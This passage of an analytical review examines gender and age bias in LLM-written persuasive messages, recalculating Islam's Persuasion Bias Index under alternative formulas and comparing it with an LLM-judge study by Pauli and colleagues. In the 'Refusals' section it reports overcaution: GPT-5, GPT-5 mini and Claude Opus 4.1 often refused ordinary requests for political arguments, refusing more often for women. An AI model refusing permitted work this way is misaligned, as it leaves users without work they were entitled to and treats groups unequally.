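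The three parts in the table don't add up to the PBI because the agency averages leave out messages with no verb that counts towards agency, while the PBI treats their agency as 0. Only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's have an agency score. Llama's agency averages are based on about 32 messages to women and 38 to men.

The table contains 12 tests, so some p-values could be below 0.05 by chance. A common and rather strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.004. The p-values for the three certainty gaps and GPT-4o's PBI gap are below this threshold, but those for Llama's PBI gap, GPT-4o's agency gap and Mistral's imperative gap are not.

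In the follow-up, Islam pooled the messages from all three models and compared each one written to a man with the matching one written to a woman. The follow-up reused the earlier messages, so its results are a more precise summary of the same data, not a replication.

| Measure | Average gap, men minus women | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PBI | 0.138 | 0.063 to 0.214 |
| Certainty | 0.129 | 0.086 to 0.171 |
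| Agency | 0.023 | −0.040 to 0.085 |
| Imperatives per message | −0.14 | −0.23 to −0.05 |

The intervals for PBI and certainty are entirely above zero, while the interval for agency includes zero. With the models combined, the higher number of imperatives in messages to women is also statistically significant.

### How large is the gender gap?

Islam reports t-values, which divide each gap by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. For the same gap, the t-value grows with the number of messages, so it doesn't directly show how large the gap is. With 220 messages per gender, multiplying a t-value by √(2/220), or about 0.095, gives the gap in standard deviations. GPT-4o's t-value for the PBI was 3.15, so its gap is about 0.30 standard deviations.

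By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 standard deviations is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random message to a man would score higher than a random message to a woman about 58% of the time in GPT-4o, 56% in Llama and 52% in Mistral, compared with 50% if there were no gap. These percentages are rough because the scores are lumpier than a bell curve.

GPT-4o's gap on the index is 0.23. Adding two commands to every message to a man would produce a gap of about that size, as would removing the only hedge from 23 of every 100 messages.

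Mistral may still treat men and women differently. The 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from about −0.09 to 0.21, which includes gaps as large as Llama's 0.125. The difference between GPT-4o's gap and Mistral's isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.12), so the study can't establish that GPT-4o is more biased than Mistral.

Most of the variation in scores has nothing to do with gender. In the follow-up, Islam found that the absolute difference between the two messages' scores in each pair averaged 0.73, about five times the average gap in favour of men. Scores for messages from the same model that differed only in the reader's age group were 0.74 apart on average, even though age had no reliable effect on the PBI.

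Theme and region don't seem to explain much of this variation, since comparing messages that share both barely narrows the confidence interval for the gender gap. Much of the variation may therefore be chance. An auditor could check this by giving a model the same prompt twice and comparing the scores.

An average for all women or all men could also hide a gap that affects only some of them. For example, a model that wrote more hesitantly only to women over 65 would show a smaller gap across all women than in that age group. Each model wrote 55 messages for every combination of gender and age group, but Islam did not analyse the combinations.

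### Results by age

The highest average PBI was for readers aged 45 to 64 in GPT-4o and Llama, and for readers over 65 in Mistral:

| Age of reader | GPT-4o | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0.429 | 0.019 | 0.248 |
| 25–44 | 0.455 | 0.035 | 0.122 |
| 45–64 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.101 |
| 65 and over | 0.337 | 0.033 | 0.318 |

Islam reports tests for only one of the six possible pairs of age groups, 45–64 against 65 and over. GPT-4o scored higher for the younger group (p = 0.028), Mistral leaned towards the older one (p = 0.055), and Llama showed no clear difference (p = 0.23). GPT-4o's averages for these two groups are the highest and lowest of the four, and a test of the two extremes is more likely to produce a low p-value by chance than a test of two groups picked in advance.

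The methods section describes an analysis of variance, which tests all four groups together, but the published PBI results by age don't include it. A rough calculation from the averages and t-values gives an F statistic of about 1.8 for GPT-4o, 0.9 for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral. F is usually around 1 when there is no real difference, and here it would have to reach about 2.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the three models shows a reliable difference in PBI by age.

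The follow-up results are consistent with this. With the three models combined, Islam found no significant PBI difference between any two age groups. The average difference between messages to people over 65 and messages to young adults was 0.002.

These results conflict with some of the study's summaries. In the preprint's abstract, Islam wrote that persuasion scores were "significantly higher for messages tailored to younger or male audiences". In the published abstract, Islam drops the claim about younger readers and says that age differences vary across models. But in the published conclusion, Islam still describes messages to younger readers as "more assertive and less hedged". The index doesn't support that description, since messages to young adults did not have the highest average PBI in any model and had the lowest in Llama. Certainty scores alone give mixed support, as they were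 higher for young adults than for people over 65 in GPT-4o and Mistral, but slightly lower in Llama.

The study's vocabulary results do support a different claim, that the models associated youth with novelty. Islam took the ten nouns most typical of the messages to each age group and applied the Word Embedding Association Test, which estimates how closely words are related from the words they appear near in large collections of text. A positive score means that the nouns are closer to words such as "novel" and "pioneering" than to words such as "heritage" and "wisdom". The scores for young adults were positive in all three models (0.067, 0.017 and 0.053), while those for people over 65 were negative (−0.118, −0.110 and −0.053). But these scores don't show how assertive the messages were, since a message about innovation or heritage can be written with or without commands.

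### Does context widen the gaps?

Islam also concludes that adding a theme and region to the prompt "substantially amplified" the differences between groups. Showing this for persuasion would require comparing the PBI gaps under minimal and context-rich prompts. The study reports only the context-rich gap, because Islam did not analyse persuasion in the 48 minimal-prompt messages.

That was reasonable, because with only eight such messages per gender from each model, even a gap of one standard deviation would usually not be statistically significant. But without a figure for the PBI gap on the minimal prompts, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's gap of 0.30 standard deviations on the context-rich prompts is larger, smaller or the same.

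Results from the other measures can't be compared directly between the two kinds of prompt, because Islam compared whole categories of words only for the minimal prompts, and individual words, formality and emotion only for the context-rich ones.

Context could plausibly widen or narrow the gap. A patriotic theme might lead a model to write about strength to men and family to women. But a theme also limits the choice of subject. If every message has to discuss animals, for instance, the model has less room to choose different subjects for men and women.

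Testing this would take many more messages. If context doubled the gap from 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations, an auditor would need about 1,400 messages per gender with each type of prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. There are only 16 minimal prompts, so the auditor would have to run each one about 175 times.

### Do newer models show the same gap?

All three models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. In the November 2026 follow-up, Islam reused the original messages rather than generating new ones with newer models. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have calculated the PBI for a current model.

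The closest recent evidence concerns gender stereotypes in general. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models between May and July 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and Mistral Small 4. It used 17 pairs of phrases, one stereotypically feminine and the other stereotypically masculine, such as one about dolls and one about action figures. The phrases did not mention the writer's gender, and the study examined which gender the models inferred. Three more pairs stated the gender outright, to check that the models could identify it.

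As the title indicates, bias was common but differed greatly between models. This makes it unlikely that gender stereotypes have disappeared from newer models. But guessing a writer's gender is a different task from writing to a reader whose gender is known, and a model could rely on stereotypes when guessing without hedging more when it writes to women. Because the models varied so much, GPT-4o's gap may also not apply to its successors.

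Repeating Islam's study on a current model would be inexpensive, since the 440 context-rich messages total only about 22,000 words. Running each prompt twice would be worthwhile. With 220 messages per gender, the original study had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of Llama's gap. Doubling the number of messages would raise that chance to more than 80%, and the repeated prompts would show how much the PBI varies between messages written for the same reader.

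## How much does the index depend on how its parts are combined?

The PBI gap between messages to men and messages to women depends heavily on the formula, especially for Llama and Mistral. Combining agency, certainty and imperatives in another defensible way can shrink or reverse the gap for the same messages. Islam did not try other formulas, but the published averages and t-values are enough to do so. The gaps, spreads and shares below are new calculations from those numbers.

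### Messages with no agency score

The PBI counts agency as zero in messages with no verb labelled as high or low agency. Such messages make up 32% of GPT-4o's output, 84% of Llama's and 45% of Mistral's. Islam doesn't state this rule in the paper, but the published averages are consistent with each other only if it was applied.

For example, 149 of GPT-4o's 220 messages to women had an agency score, with an average of 0.423. Counting the other 71 messages as zeros lowers that average to 0.286. Adding −0.186 for certainty and 0.235 for imperatives gives 0.335, the published PBI. Without the zeros, the result would be 0.471.

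The messages that had an agency score averaged 0.51 in GPT-4o, 0.57 in Llama and 0.32 in Mistral, so a message with no listed verb tends to lose about that much. This also distorts comparisons. Among Llama's scored messages, agency was lower for men (0.50 against 0.66), but the difference almost disappears in the PBI, partly because six more of the messages to men had a score.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard guide to building indices. It describes three ways to handle missing values: leave out the incomplete cases, fill each gap with one estimate, or fill it with several to show the uncertainty. It quotes two statisticians who called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous", but as a rule of thumb it advises against leaving cases out when more than 5% of values are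 missing.

Replacing each missing score with the average for the same model and gender would change the gender gap in PBI from 0.228 to 0.285 in GPT-4o and from 0.063 to 0.065 in Mistral. In Llama, the gap would change from 0.125 to −0.022, so messages to women would score slightly higher. This reversal is weak evidence because the method assumes that 370 unscored messages resemble the 70 scored ones, whose gender difference was not statistically significant. With one average for both genders, Llama's gap would be 0.109.

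No estimate fully solves the problem of a message with no listed verb, because the message has no agency ratio to recover. It is unlike a skipped survey question about income, where the person still has an income. Someone would have to read the message to find out whether it expresses agency in other words.

### Which part produces the gap?

Because the PBI is a sum, the gap between its scores for messages to men and to women divides exactly into three contributions, one from each part. A positive contribution means that the part raised the scores of messages to men relative to those to women. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

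| Model | Agency | Certainty | Imperatives | PBI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 | 0.228 |
| Llama | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 | 0.125 |
| Mistral | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 | 0.063 |

Certainty contributes about the same amount to the PBI gap in every model. That amount is roughly half of GPT-4o's gap and more than the whole gap in Llama and Mistral, where the other two parts slightly favour women and so offset some of it. The gaps differ between models mainly because of agency.

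For Llama and Mistral, then, a finding about "persuasion" reflects a short list of certainty words and hedges. If half of the certainty gap came from counting "we can" as a hedge, correcting this would reduce the PBI gap to 0.002 for Mistral and 0.055 for Llama, while GPT-4o's would still be 0.167.

### How much should a command count?

Because all three models used more imperatives when writing to women, raising Islam's multiplier of 0.1 reduces the gap in favour of men. For Mistral, with *w* as the multiplier,

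gap = 0.083 − 0.20*w*

The gap is zero when *w* is about 0.42. The table shows what happens to each model's gap at other values:

| Value of each imperative | GPT-4o | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (imperatives ignored) | 0.243 | 0.132 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 (Islam's choice) | 0.228 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.115 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.098 | −0.017 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.064 | −0.117 |

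GPT-4o's gap would reverse only once each imperative was worth about 1.6 points, and Llama's only at about 1.9. Mistral's reversed gap of −0.117 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the model favours women. But counting each imperative as 0.5 points is no less reasonable than counting it as 0.1, and the direction of Mistral's result depends on which value the auditor picks.

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one part makes up for a loss in another. If a message contains no other certainty words or hedges, adding "might" lowers its PBI by a full point. Making up that loss would take ten commands, and a 50-word message has hardly any room for them. Few readers would agree that the three commands in "Call now, sign up, tell your friends" add less force than a single "might" would remove.

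Islam justifies the multiplier as a way to "balance sparsity" and on the grounds that imperatives are infrequent and do not dominate the index. But the average message contains about two imperatives, while most messages have a certainty score of zero. Some scaling is still sensible, because at full value imperatives would account for 60% or more of the variation in the index.

### Are equal weights equal?

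Islam adds the parts without further weights because equal weighting "avoids imposing subjective priors" about which part matters most. This is simple, and it prevents a researcher from choosing weights after seeing which ones produce the largest gap.

The OECD handbook points out that equal weighting still assigns weights, and that it can disguise the lack of any evidence for them. The handbook regards all weights as value judgements, however an analyst arrives at them.

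Equal weights also don't give the parts equal influence. If a teacher adds the marks from two exams and everyone gets about 70 in the first, the second decides the ranking. In the PBI, the parts differ in how much they vary between messages, so their shares of the total variation differ too:

| Model | Agency | Certainty | Imperatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | about 2% |
| Llama | 37% | 61% | about 2% |
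| Mistral | 69% | 29% | about 2% |

Ranking GPT-4o's messages by PBI therefore mostly ranks them by agency, while ranking Llama's mostly ranks them by certainty. Llama's agency scores vary less only because 84% of its messages scored zero. The formula measures something different in each model, so a comparison of their PBI gaps is hard to interpret.

One part of the index can account for most of the variation between individual messages without producing the gap between groups. In Mistral, agency accounts for most of the variation but slightly favours women, so it adds a lot of noise and hides the difference in certainty. Imperatives contribute little to the variation or the gap in any of the models. Each imperative would have to count for about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the model, for imperatives to vary as much as certainty does.

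### One trait or three?

Whether the parts should be combined into one number depends on what that number is meant to represent. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of measure by the direction of cause and effect.

In a reflective measure, one underlying trait causes all the indicators. Anxiety, for instance, can cause worry, poor sleep and a racing heart. People with more of one symptom should tend to have more of the others, so a questionnaire could drop one question and still measure anxiety.

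In a formative measure, the indicators together make up the concept. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which the OECD handbook uses as its main example, combines measures such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. A country can have many patents and poor schooling, so the indicators don't have to rise and fall together. But removing schooling would change what the index means.

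Islam defines the PBI as a formative composite of agentic, assertive and directive framing. But the paper also refers to "persuasive intensity", which suggests a single trait that messages have to varying degrees. If the models had a general tendency to push some readers harder, messages with high agency should also tend to have high certainty and more commands.

The published figures suggest that agency and certainty had little or no correlation. If their correlation were 0.3 in GPT-4o's messages, the standard deviation of the PBI would be about 0.85. Islam's t-value implies 0.76, the value expected if none of the parts were correlated. Llama and Mistral show the same pattern. We can learn little about imperatives this way, because the multiplier makes them too small to affect the total. In the gender averages, however, imperatives and certainty moved in opposite directions, with messages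 to men having higher certainty and fewer imperatives.

Errors in counting phrases such as "we can" could be hiding a real correlation between the parts. Until someone corrects these errors and finds that correlation, there is no good reason to treat the PBI as a measure of one trait.

Much larger AI benchmarks have similar problems. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 AI models performed on HarmBench, a safety test. They fitted statistical models to some of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with a single trait had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. A single HarmBench score therefore combines different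 behaviours, so two AI models with the same score may be safe in different ways.

If the PBI is treated as a formative index, its parts don't have to correlate, but it needs a stronger definition. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* treats checking a measure's content as optional for reflective measures and mandatory for formative ones. Islam would have to explain why agency, certainty and imperatives make up persuasive framing while emotional appeals, flattery and the reasons offered to the reader do not. The weights would also need to be justified, because they are part of the definition.

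Adding the parts also lets one make up for another. "You might slice your energy bill" has an agency score of 1 for "slice", a certainty score of −1 for "might" and no command, so its PBI is 0. "Lower bills, cleaner air" also scores 0 because it contains none of the listed words. The OECD handbook suggests multiplying indicators instead of adding them when a high score on one should not fully offset a low score on another. PBI scores would need rescaling first because they can be zero or negative.

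### Putting the parts on a common scale

The usual remedy for unequal spreads is normalisation, which converts every part to a common scale before adding them. The most familiar method is standardisation. For a score *x*,

*z* = (*x* − average) / standard deviation

The index is then the sum of the three *z* values. Each has a standard deviation of 1, so no part dominates the index just because its raw scores vary more.

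The auditor should standardise scores using the average and standard deviation of all the messages together, so that the same wording gets the same score in every model. Standardising messages to men and women separately would give both groups an average of zero and erase the gap between them. If each model were standardised separately, one hedge would lower a message's score by about 2.8 points in GPT-4o but 2.1 in Llama, because GPT-4o's certainty scores vary less.

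Min-max scaling is an alternative that sets the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1:

scaled score = (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Min-max scaling makes the result depend on the most extreme messages. If agency and certainty both ran from −1 to 1 and the number of imperatives ran from 0 to 5, scaling would have the same effect as raising Islam's multiplier from 0.1 to 0.4, and Mistral's gap would almost vanish. If the highest count were 4, the equivalent multiplier would be 0.5 and the gap would reverse. A single message with unusually many imperatives could therefore change which gender Mistral appears to favour.

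### Taking the weights from people

Normalisation gives the parts similar influence on the index, but it cannot show how much influence each should have. Factor analysis cannot show this either, because it derives weights from the correlations between indicators and, according to the OECD handbook, produces no weights when the indicators are uncorrelated.

Experts can also set the weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the average shares become the weights. For its Fiscal Advocacy Index, the OECD consulted an expert group on both the variables and the weights.

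Experts may find it hard to state how many commands equal one hedge, but readers can judge whole messages. An auditor could ask people how strongly each message pushes its reader to act, then find the weights that best predict their ratings:

rating = *a* + *b*₁ × agency + *b*₂ × certainty + *b*₃ × imperatives + error

Suppose the fitted weights had the invented values of 0.2 for agency, 0.5 for certainty and 0.3 for each imperative. GPT-4o's messages to men would then have a predicted rating 0.04 points higher than its messages to women, while Mistral's would be 0.01 points lower. Real fitted weights would have a clear meaning because they would predict how much pressure readers perceive.

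The handbook also describes conjoint analysis, in which people choose between alternatives and researchers infer the weights from their choices. An auditor could show people two messages and ask which is pushier. The weights would still depend on who answered, how the question was framed and how accurate the counts were. For example, if the program records "we can" as a hedge, the fitted weight for certainty will reflect that mistake.

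### Testing the choices together

The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index under different assumptions to see whether its conclusions hold. In its worked example, South Korea ranks 5th of 23 countries in technology with equal weights, 2nd with one set of expert weights and 16th when the equally weighted indicators are multiplied instead of added.

The next table does this for the PBI, with gaps in standard deviations. With 220 messages per gender, a gap needs to be at least about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The figures in every row except the first assume that the parts are uncorrelated.

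| Formula | GPT-4o | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Without agency | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Without certainty | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Without imperatives | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Each imperative worth 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Standardised parts | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

All three models, including Mistral, have a significant gap when agency is dropped from the index, but none does when certainty is dropped instead. When the parts are standardised, only GPT-4o's gap remains significant. A reader could therefore conclude that all, some or none of the models write differently to men and women, depending on the formula.

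A sensitivity analysis goes further and estimates how much each choice contributes to the disagreement. For a given choice, the handbook's basic measure is

*S* = variance of the average result across the options for that choice / total variance of the results

A small version for the PBI could combine two choices: whether missing agency scores become zero or the average for the same model and gender, and whether an imperative is worth 0.1 or 0.5. These produce four possible gaps for each model:

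| Missing agency scores | Value of each imperative | GPT-4o | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.098 | −0.017 |
| Group average | 0.1 | 0.285 | −0.022 | 0.065 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.049 | −0.015 |

The treatment of missing scores accounts for 97% of the variance in Llama's results, about half in GPT-4o's and less than 1% in Mistral's. The value assigned to an imperative accounts for the rest. To get a firmer result for Llama, an auditor should therefore find a better way to detect agency. For Mistral, the auditor should find out how much force readers attribute to a command.

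These percentages depend on the options tested. A full analysis would include more options and draw thousands of random combinations of them. It would also need the scores of individual messages, since averages can't show how the parts vary together.

### Keeping the scores separate

An auditor can avoid most of these choices by reporting a profile, which gives the gap for each feature separately:

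profile = (agency gap, certainty gap, imperative gap)

Mistral's profile would show lower agency for men among the messages with a score (−0.04), higher certainty (0.12) and fewer imperatives (−0.20 per message). Readers can't see from its PBI gap of 0.06 alone that the features point in different directions. With a profile, the auditor can also print the number of scored messages beside each gap, which makes the missing data visible.

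Pauli and colleagues took this approach on a larger scale, using a language model to judge 19 categories of persuasive language. With so many results, readers may struggle to see an overall pattern. A composite index is easier to remember and allows a simple ranking.

In a 2024 presentation on composite indices, Mazziotta, of Italy's national statistics institute, justified combining indicators by arguing that people cannot see more than three dimensions. The PBI has only three parts, so a small table can show them all. An auditor who also wanted a single number could publish it beside the table, with the range of values it takes under other reasonable formulas.

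## Do audits that use other methods find the same pattern?

Islam's index counts words, and much of its gender gap comes from a few of them, such as "can". If models write differently to men and women, a method that doesn't rely on word lists should also find a difference. Pauli and colleagues used a language model to compare whole texts. In general, texts for men were more agentic and direct, while texts for women were warmer and more polite. This fits Islam's finding that messages to women contain more hedges, but not the finding that they contain slightly more commands.

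### Comparing texts in pairs

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to invent requests and kept 150 for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, such as asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts or arguing for lowering the voting age to 16. Each request had two versions that differed only in whether the coworker, sibling or audience was described as "female" or "male". The researchers asked 13 models to answer each version in two or three sentences.

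GPT-4o then acted as the judge. It compared the two texts in each pair on 19 categories, with scores from −3 (much more in the second text) to 3 (much more in the first). LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first, so GPT-4o scored every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results:

score = (score with the women's text first − score with the men's text first) / 2

If GPT-4o rates the women's text slightly warmer in both orders, the two scores are 1 and −1, and the combined score is 1. If it rates whichever text comes first slightly warmer, both scores are 1 and the combined score is 0.

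The categories come from five sources, including Aristotle's three kinds of appeal and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. Ten of them formed a pattern that was broadly the same across models:

| Source | More in texts for women | More in texts for men | Not part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's appeals | Emotion | Logic | Credibility |
| Cialdini's principles | Liking | None | Reciprocity, commitment, authority, scarcity, social proof |
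| Agency and communion | Communal | Agentic | None |
| Goals of an interaction | Relational | Instrumental (getting something done) | Identity |
| Tone | Affectionate, polite | Direct | Formal, playful |

With 19 tests per model, about one result per model would be statistically significant by chance alone. But chance would not repeatedly produce significant results in the same categories and in the same direction, so the overall pattern is convincing.

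### How large are the differences?

The average differences were small. For Llama 3.3, no category differed by much more than 0.2 points in the messages, although some differed by about 0.6 in the arguments. Pauli and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid zeros and choose 1 or −1 for even a minor difference, so an average of 0.2 could mean the women's text was slightly warmer in 60% of pairs and slightly less warm in the other 40%.

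To compare models, the researchers added up the absolute values of all 19 average differences. For messages, the totals ranged from roughly 2 to 4. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest total and Qwen2.5 the smallest, and GPT-5's was significantly larger than the older GPT-4.1's. The ranking depended on the task, since Llama 3.3 had one of the smaller totals for messages but one of the larger for arguments.

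These totals need a baseline, because chance differences don't cancel out when their direction is ignored. If a model treated men and women identically and its scores in each category had a standard deviation of 0.8, the total over 150 pairs would still be about 1. An auditor could find the baseline by giving a model the same prompt twice and having the judge compare the two answers. The total also counts some differences several times, since a warm message is likely to score as communal, affectionate and relational.

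The prompts may also have encouraged stereotypes. Pauli and colleagues told the models to act as a rhetorician who "knows how to persuade different target groups", which seems to invite them to tailor their text to each group. The prompts also used "my female sibling", an unusual phrase that draws attention to gender. An ordinary request that mentions "my sister" might produce a smaller gap.

There is some evidence that such framing affects what models write. In *Identity by Design?*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues had 13 models play a psychologist of a stated gender and write character profiles for other AI agents. The psychologist's gender affected the profiles, and the effect was stronger when the instructions used a theory of personality traits.

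### Refusals

All 13 models wrote the personal messages, but three of them often refused to write political arguments for a male or female audience:

| Model | Refused for women | Refused for men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |

Pauli and colleagues left these models out of the argument test. They also dropped ten requests that some of the other models refused. Several of these requests were about gender, such as gender quotas in parliament. The results for arguments therefore come from ten models and 140 requests, and exclude three of the newest models in the study.

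Excluding GPT-5 was sensible because it wrote only 23 arguments aimed at women, too few for a fair comparison. But its refusals also differed by gender. It wrote 46 arguments aimed at men, so a campaigner using these prompts would have received an argument aimed at men twice as often as one aimed at women. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, though it could explain the differences for the other two models. An audit that scores only finished texts would miss this, so refusal rates for each group belong in the results.

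### Sixteen languages

The researchers repeated the message test in 15 more languages with one model, GPT-5 mini. The same categories mostly favoured the same gender, but the size of the gap varied. It was largest in Chinese and smallest in Vietnamese. The gap in Chinese was significantly larger than in every other language except English. The size of the gap in a language was not correlated with gender inequality in the country where most of its speakers live.

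The requests were in English, and only the answers were in other languages. This kept the prompts the same across languages, but it also meant every request described the reader with the English word "female" or "male". A Vietnamese speaker would normally write the whole request in Vietnamese, which might bring up different associations.

GPT-4o's scores may also be less reliable in some languages. When the researchers had another model translate the answers into English and scored them again, the gap usually changed by less than 15%, but for Vietnamese it changed by about half. Vietnamese may not actually have the smallest gap.

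### Can the judge be trusted?

A language model that has learned gender stereotypes could also apply them when it judges texts. Pauli and colleagues ran several checks for this and other problems, using only the texts by Llama 3.3:

| Check | Messages | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a second judge, Qwen2.5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Correlation after replacing gendered words with neutral ones | 0.99 | 0.99 |
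| Scores that stayed consistent when the texts swapped places | 75% | 81% |

The correlations compare two lists of 19 category averages. They show that the categories came out in nearly the same order each time, but not that the judges agreed about individual texts. They also don't measure the size of the gap. If removing gendered words had cut every difference in half, the correlation would still have been perfect.

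The check on gendered words was easy to pass for messages, because only 11% of those to women and 13% of those to men contained such words. Most texts therefore didn't change. The arguments were a harder test, because gendered words appeared in 98% of those for women and 73% of those for men. Other clues to the audience could still remain. For example, the argument for a lower voting age mentions reproductive rights only in the version for women.

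If GPT-4o, the judge, rarely gave zeros for "no difference", it might report differences between any two texts. To test the method on something other than gender, the researchers compared requests that gave a sincere reason ("because I want to spend quality time together") with ones that gave a false reason ("pretending that"). Some models hardly changed their style. In Llama 3.3's messages, 23% of these pairs had no difference in any category, compared with 6% of the gender pairs, so GPT-4o could give zeros.

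The researchers also counted words, a method that doesn't require a judge. In Llama 3.3's messages, "dear" appeared 12 times for women and once for men, while "hey" appeared 16 times for women and 32 times for men. In its arguments, "family" and "understand" were more common for women, while "freedom", "individual" and "innovation" were more common for men.

One of these words, "empower", shows why it matters whose agency a text describes. It appeared 35 times in arguments for women and four times in those for men. The word sounds agentic, but in "Lowering the voting age to 16 would empower young women", the policy gives the women power. The version for men uses the phrase "allowing them to shape the world they will inherit", in which the young men do the shaping.

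### How can people disagree and still confirm the trend?

The last check used human readers. Seven volunteers compared the 150 pairs of messages, with two reading each pair, and 11 paid workers compared 140 pairs of arguments, with three reading each pair. They were asked which text was warmer, more emotional or more focused on togetherness, and then which was more practical, direct or focused on achievement. In both sets, they chose the women's text significantly more often for the first question and the men's text significantly more often for the second.

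But they often disagreed about individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0.09, barely above the level expected by chance. (The paper gives the top of the range as 20.2, presumably a misprint for about 0.20.)

Both results can be true. Suppose readers call the women's text warmer 60% of the time and the men's text warmer 40% of the time, whichever pair they see. Two readers would then make the same choice for 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Yet if two readers each judged 150 pairs, they would cast about 180 votes for the women's texts and 120 for the men's. If there were no tendency either way, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

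The study therefore supports conclusions about how Llama 3.3 writes on average, but not about whether a particular message is biased. To flag single messages, an auditor would need a measure on which readers agree much more often.

The readers' answers don't confirm each of the 19 categories either, because each question covered several at once. Someone might have chosen the men's text because it was more practical, even if it was no more direct. In the arguments, readers could usually tell who the audience was from phrases like "As a woman", and their own stereotypes may have influenced their choices. The messages give stronger evidence because few of them mentioned gender.

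### Comparison with the Persuasion Bias Index

Both studies tested texts written for men and women, but they defined the features differently:

| Feature | How Islam measured it | What Islam found | Closest category in Pauli and colleagues | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | High-agency and low-agency verbs | No consistent gap | Agentic: achievement, independence, competence | More for men |
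| Hedging | Words such as "might" and "can" | More for women | Polite: deferential, hedged, respectful | More for women |
| Commands | Imperative verbs | Slightly more for women | Direct: explicit, unambiguous requests or statements | More for men |
| Warmth | Warm words (in the follow-up) | More for women | Communal and affectionate | More for women |

The studies' results agree most clearly on warmth. They also appear to agree on hedging, although a text can score as polite because it is respectful, even if it contains no hedges. Many of the hedges counted in Islam's study may be uses of "together, we can", so both results could partly reflect a greater appeal to togetherness in texts for women.

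The two studies disagree about agency even for Llama 3.3, which both tested. GPT-4o rated Llama's texts for men as more agentic, but Islam found no reliable difference in Llama's verbs. The verb list covered only 70 of Llama's 440 messages, so it may have missed a real difference. The tasks also differed, since a climate campaign leaves less room for individual goals than a request to a friend.

The results for commands are compatible, because a text can make a direct request without an imperative. For example, Llama 3.3 wrote messages to two teachers for a student who wants to have class outdoors. The message to the male teacher ends by asking whether the next class could be held outside. The message to the female teacher praises the idea, calls it "a breath of fresh air" and never asks. Neither contains an imperative, so Islam's third measure should score both zero despite this difference.

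Pauli and colleagues did not count imperatives, and Islam did not ask a judge about directness in the original study. Running both methods on both sets of texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the prompts.

### Does closing the gap in the index make messages more alike?

Islam did use LLM judges in the follow-up study, to test whether edits that reduced the difference in PBI also made messages more similar in style. A simple program changed the words that affect the PBI, and these edits reduced the average difference between paired messages to men and women from 0.73 to 0.31. Two models that were not used for the editing, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth.

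Both judges rated the edited pairs slightly less alike than the originals. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average difference rose by 0.05 for Gemma and 0.06 for Olmo. Rewriting the messages with a language model instead of a simple program had the same effect, and so did editing pairs of messages for different age groups.

This can happen because one part of the PBI can offset another, so two messages with equal scores may be very different. The edits may also have introduced a new difference by making some messages sound unnatural.

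The judges are not a reliable standard either. Gemma and Olmo gave identical ratings for as few as 25% of pairs on some questions, and Olmo's ratings were higher on all of them. One human rater's scores correlated at only 0.21 to 0.35 with those of two LLM judges. Still, both judges' ratings moved in the opposite direction from the index, so a smaller PBI gap is not enough to show that men and women now receive more similar messages.

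### Text about men and women

Wan and colleagues' 2023 study, which produced the reference letters for Kelly and Joseph, gave models two kinds of prompts. Some contained only a few details about the person, while others included a paragraph about their life and career. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* later extended the short prompts to biographies and reviews of professors, and added race to the comparison.

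That benchmark has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for professor reviews. Each prompt includes a name, a gender, one of four racial groups and details such as an occupation or university department. The models were GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all much weaker than current ones. Each text's score was its percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones.

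The table shows how many points higher the average score was for men. The first column of figures is for the texts that Wan and Chang used for comparison.

| Type of text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.12 | 8.49 | 10.87 | 8.51 |
| Professor reviews | 1.86 | 6.57 | 8.14 | 11.51 |
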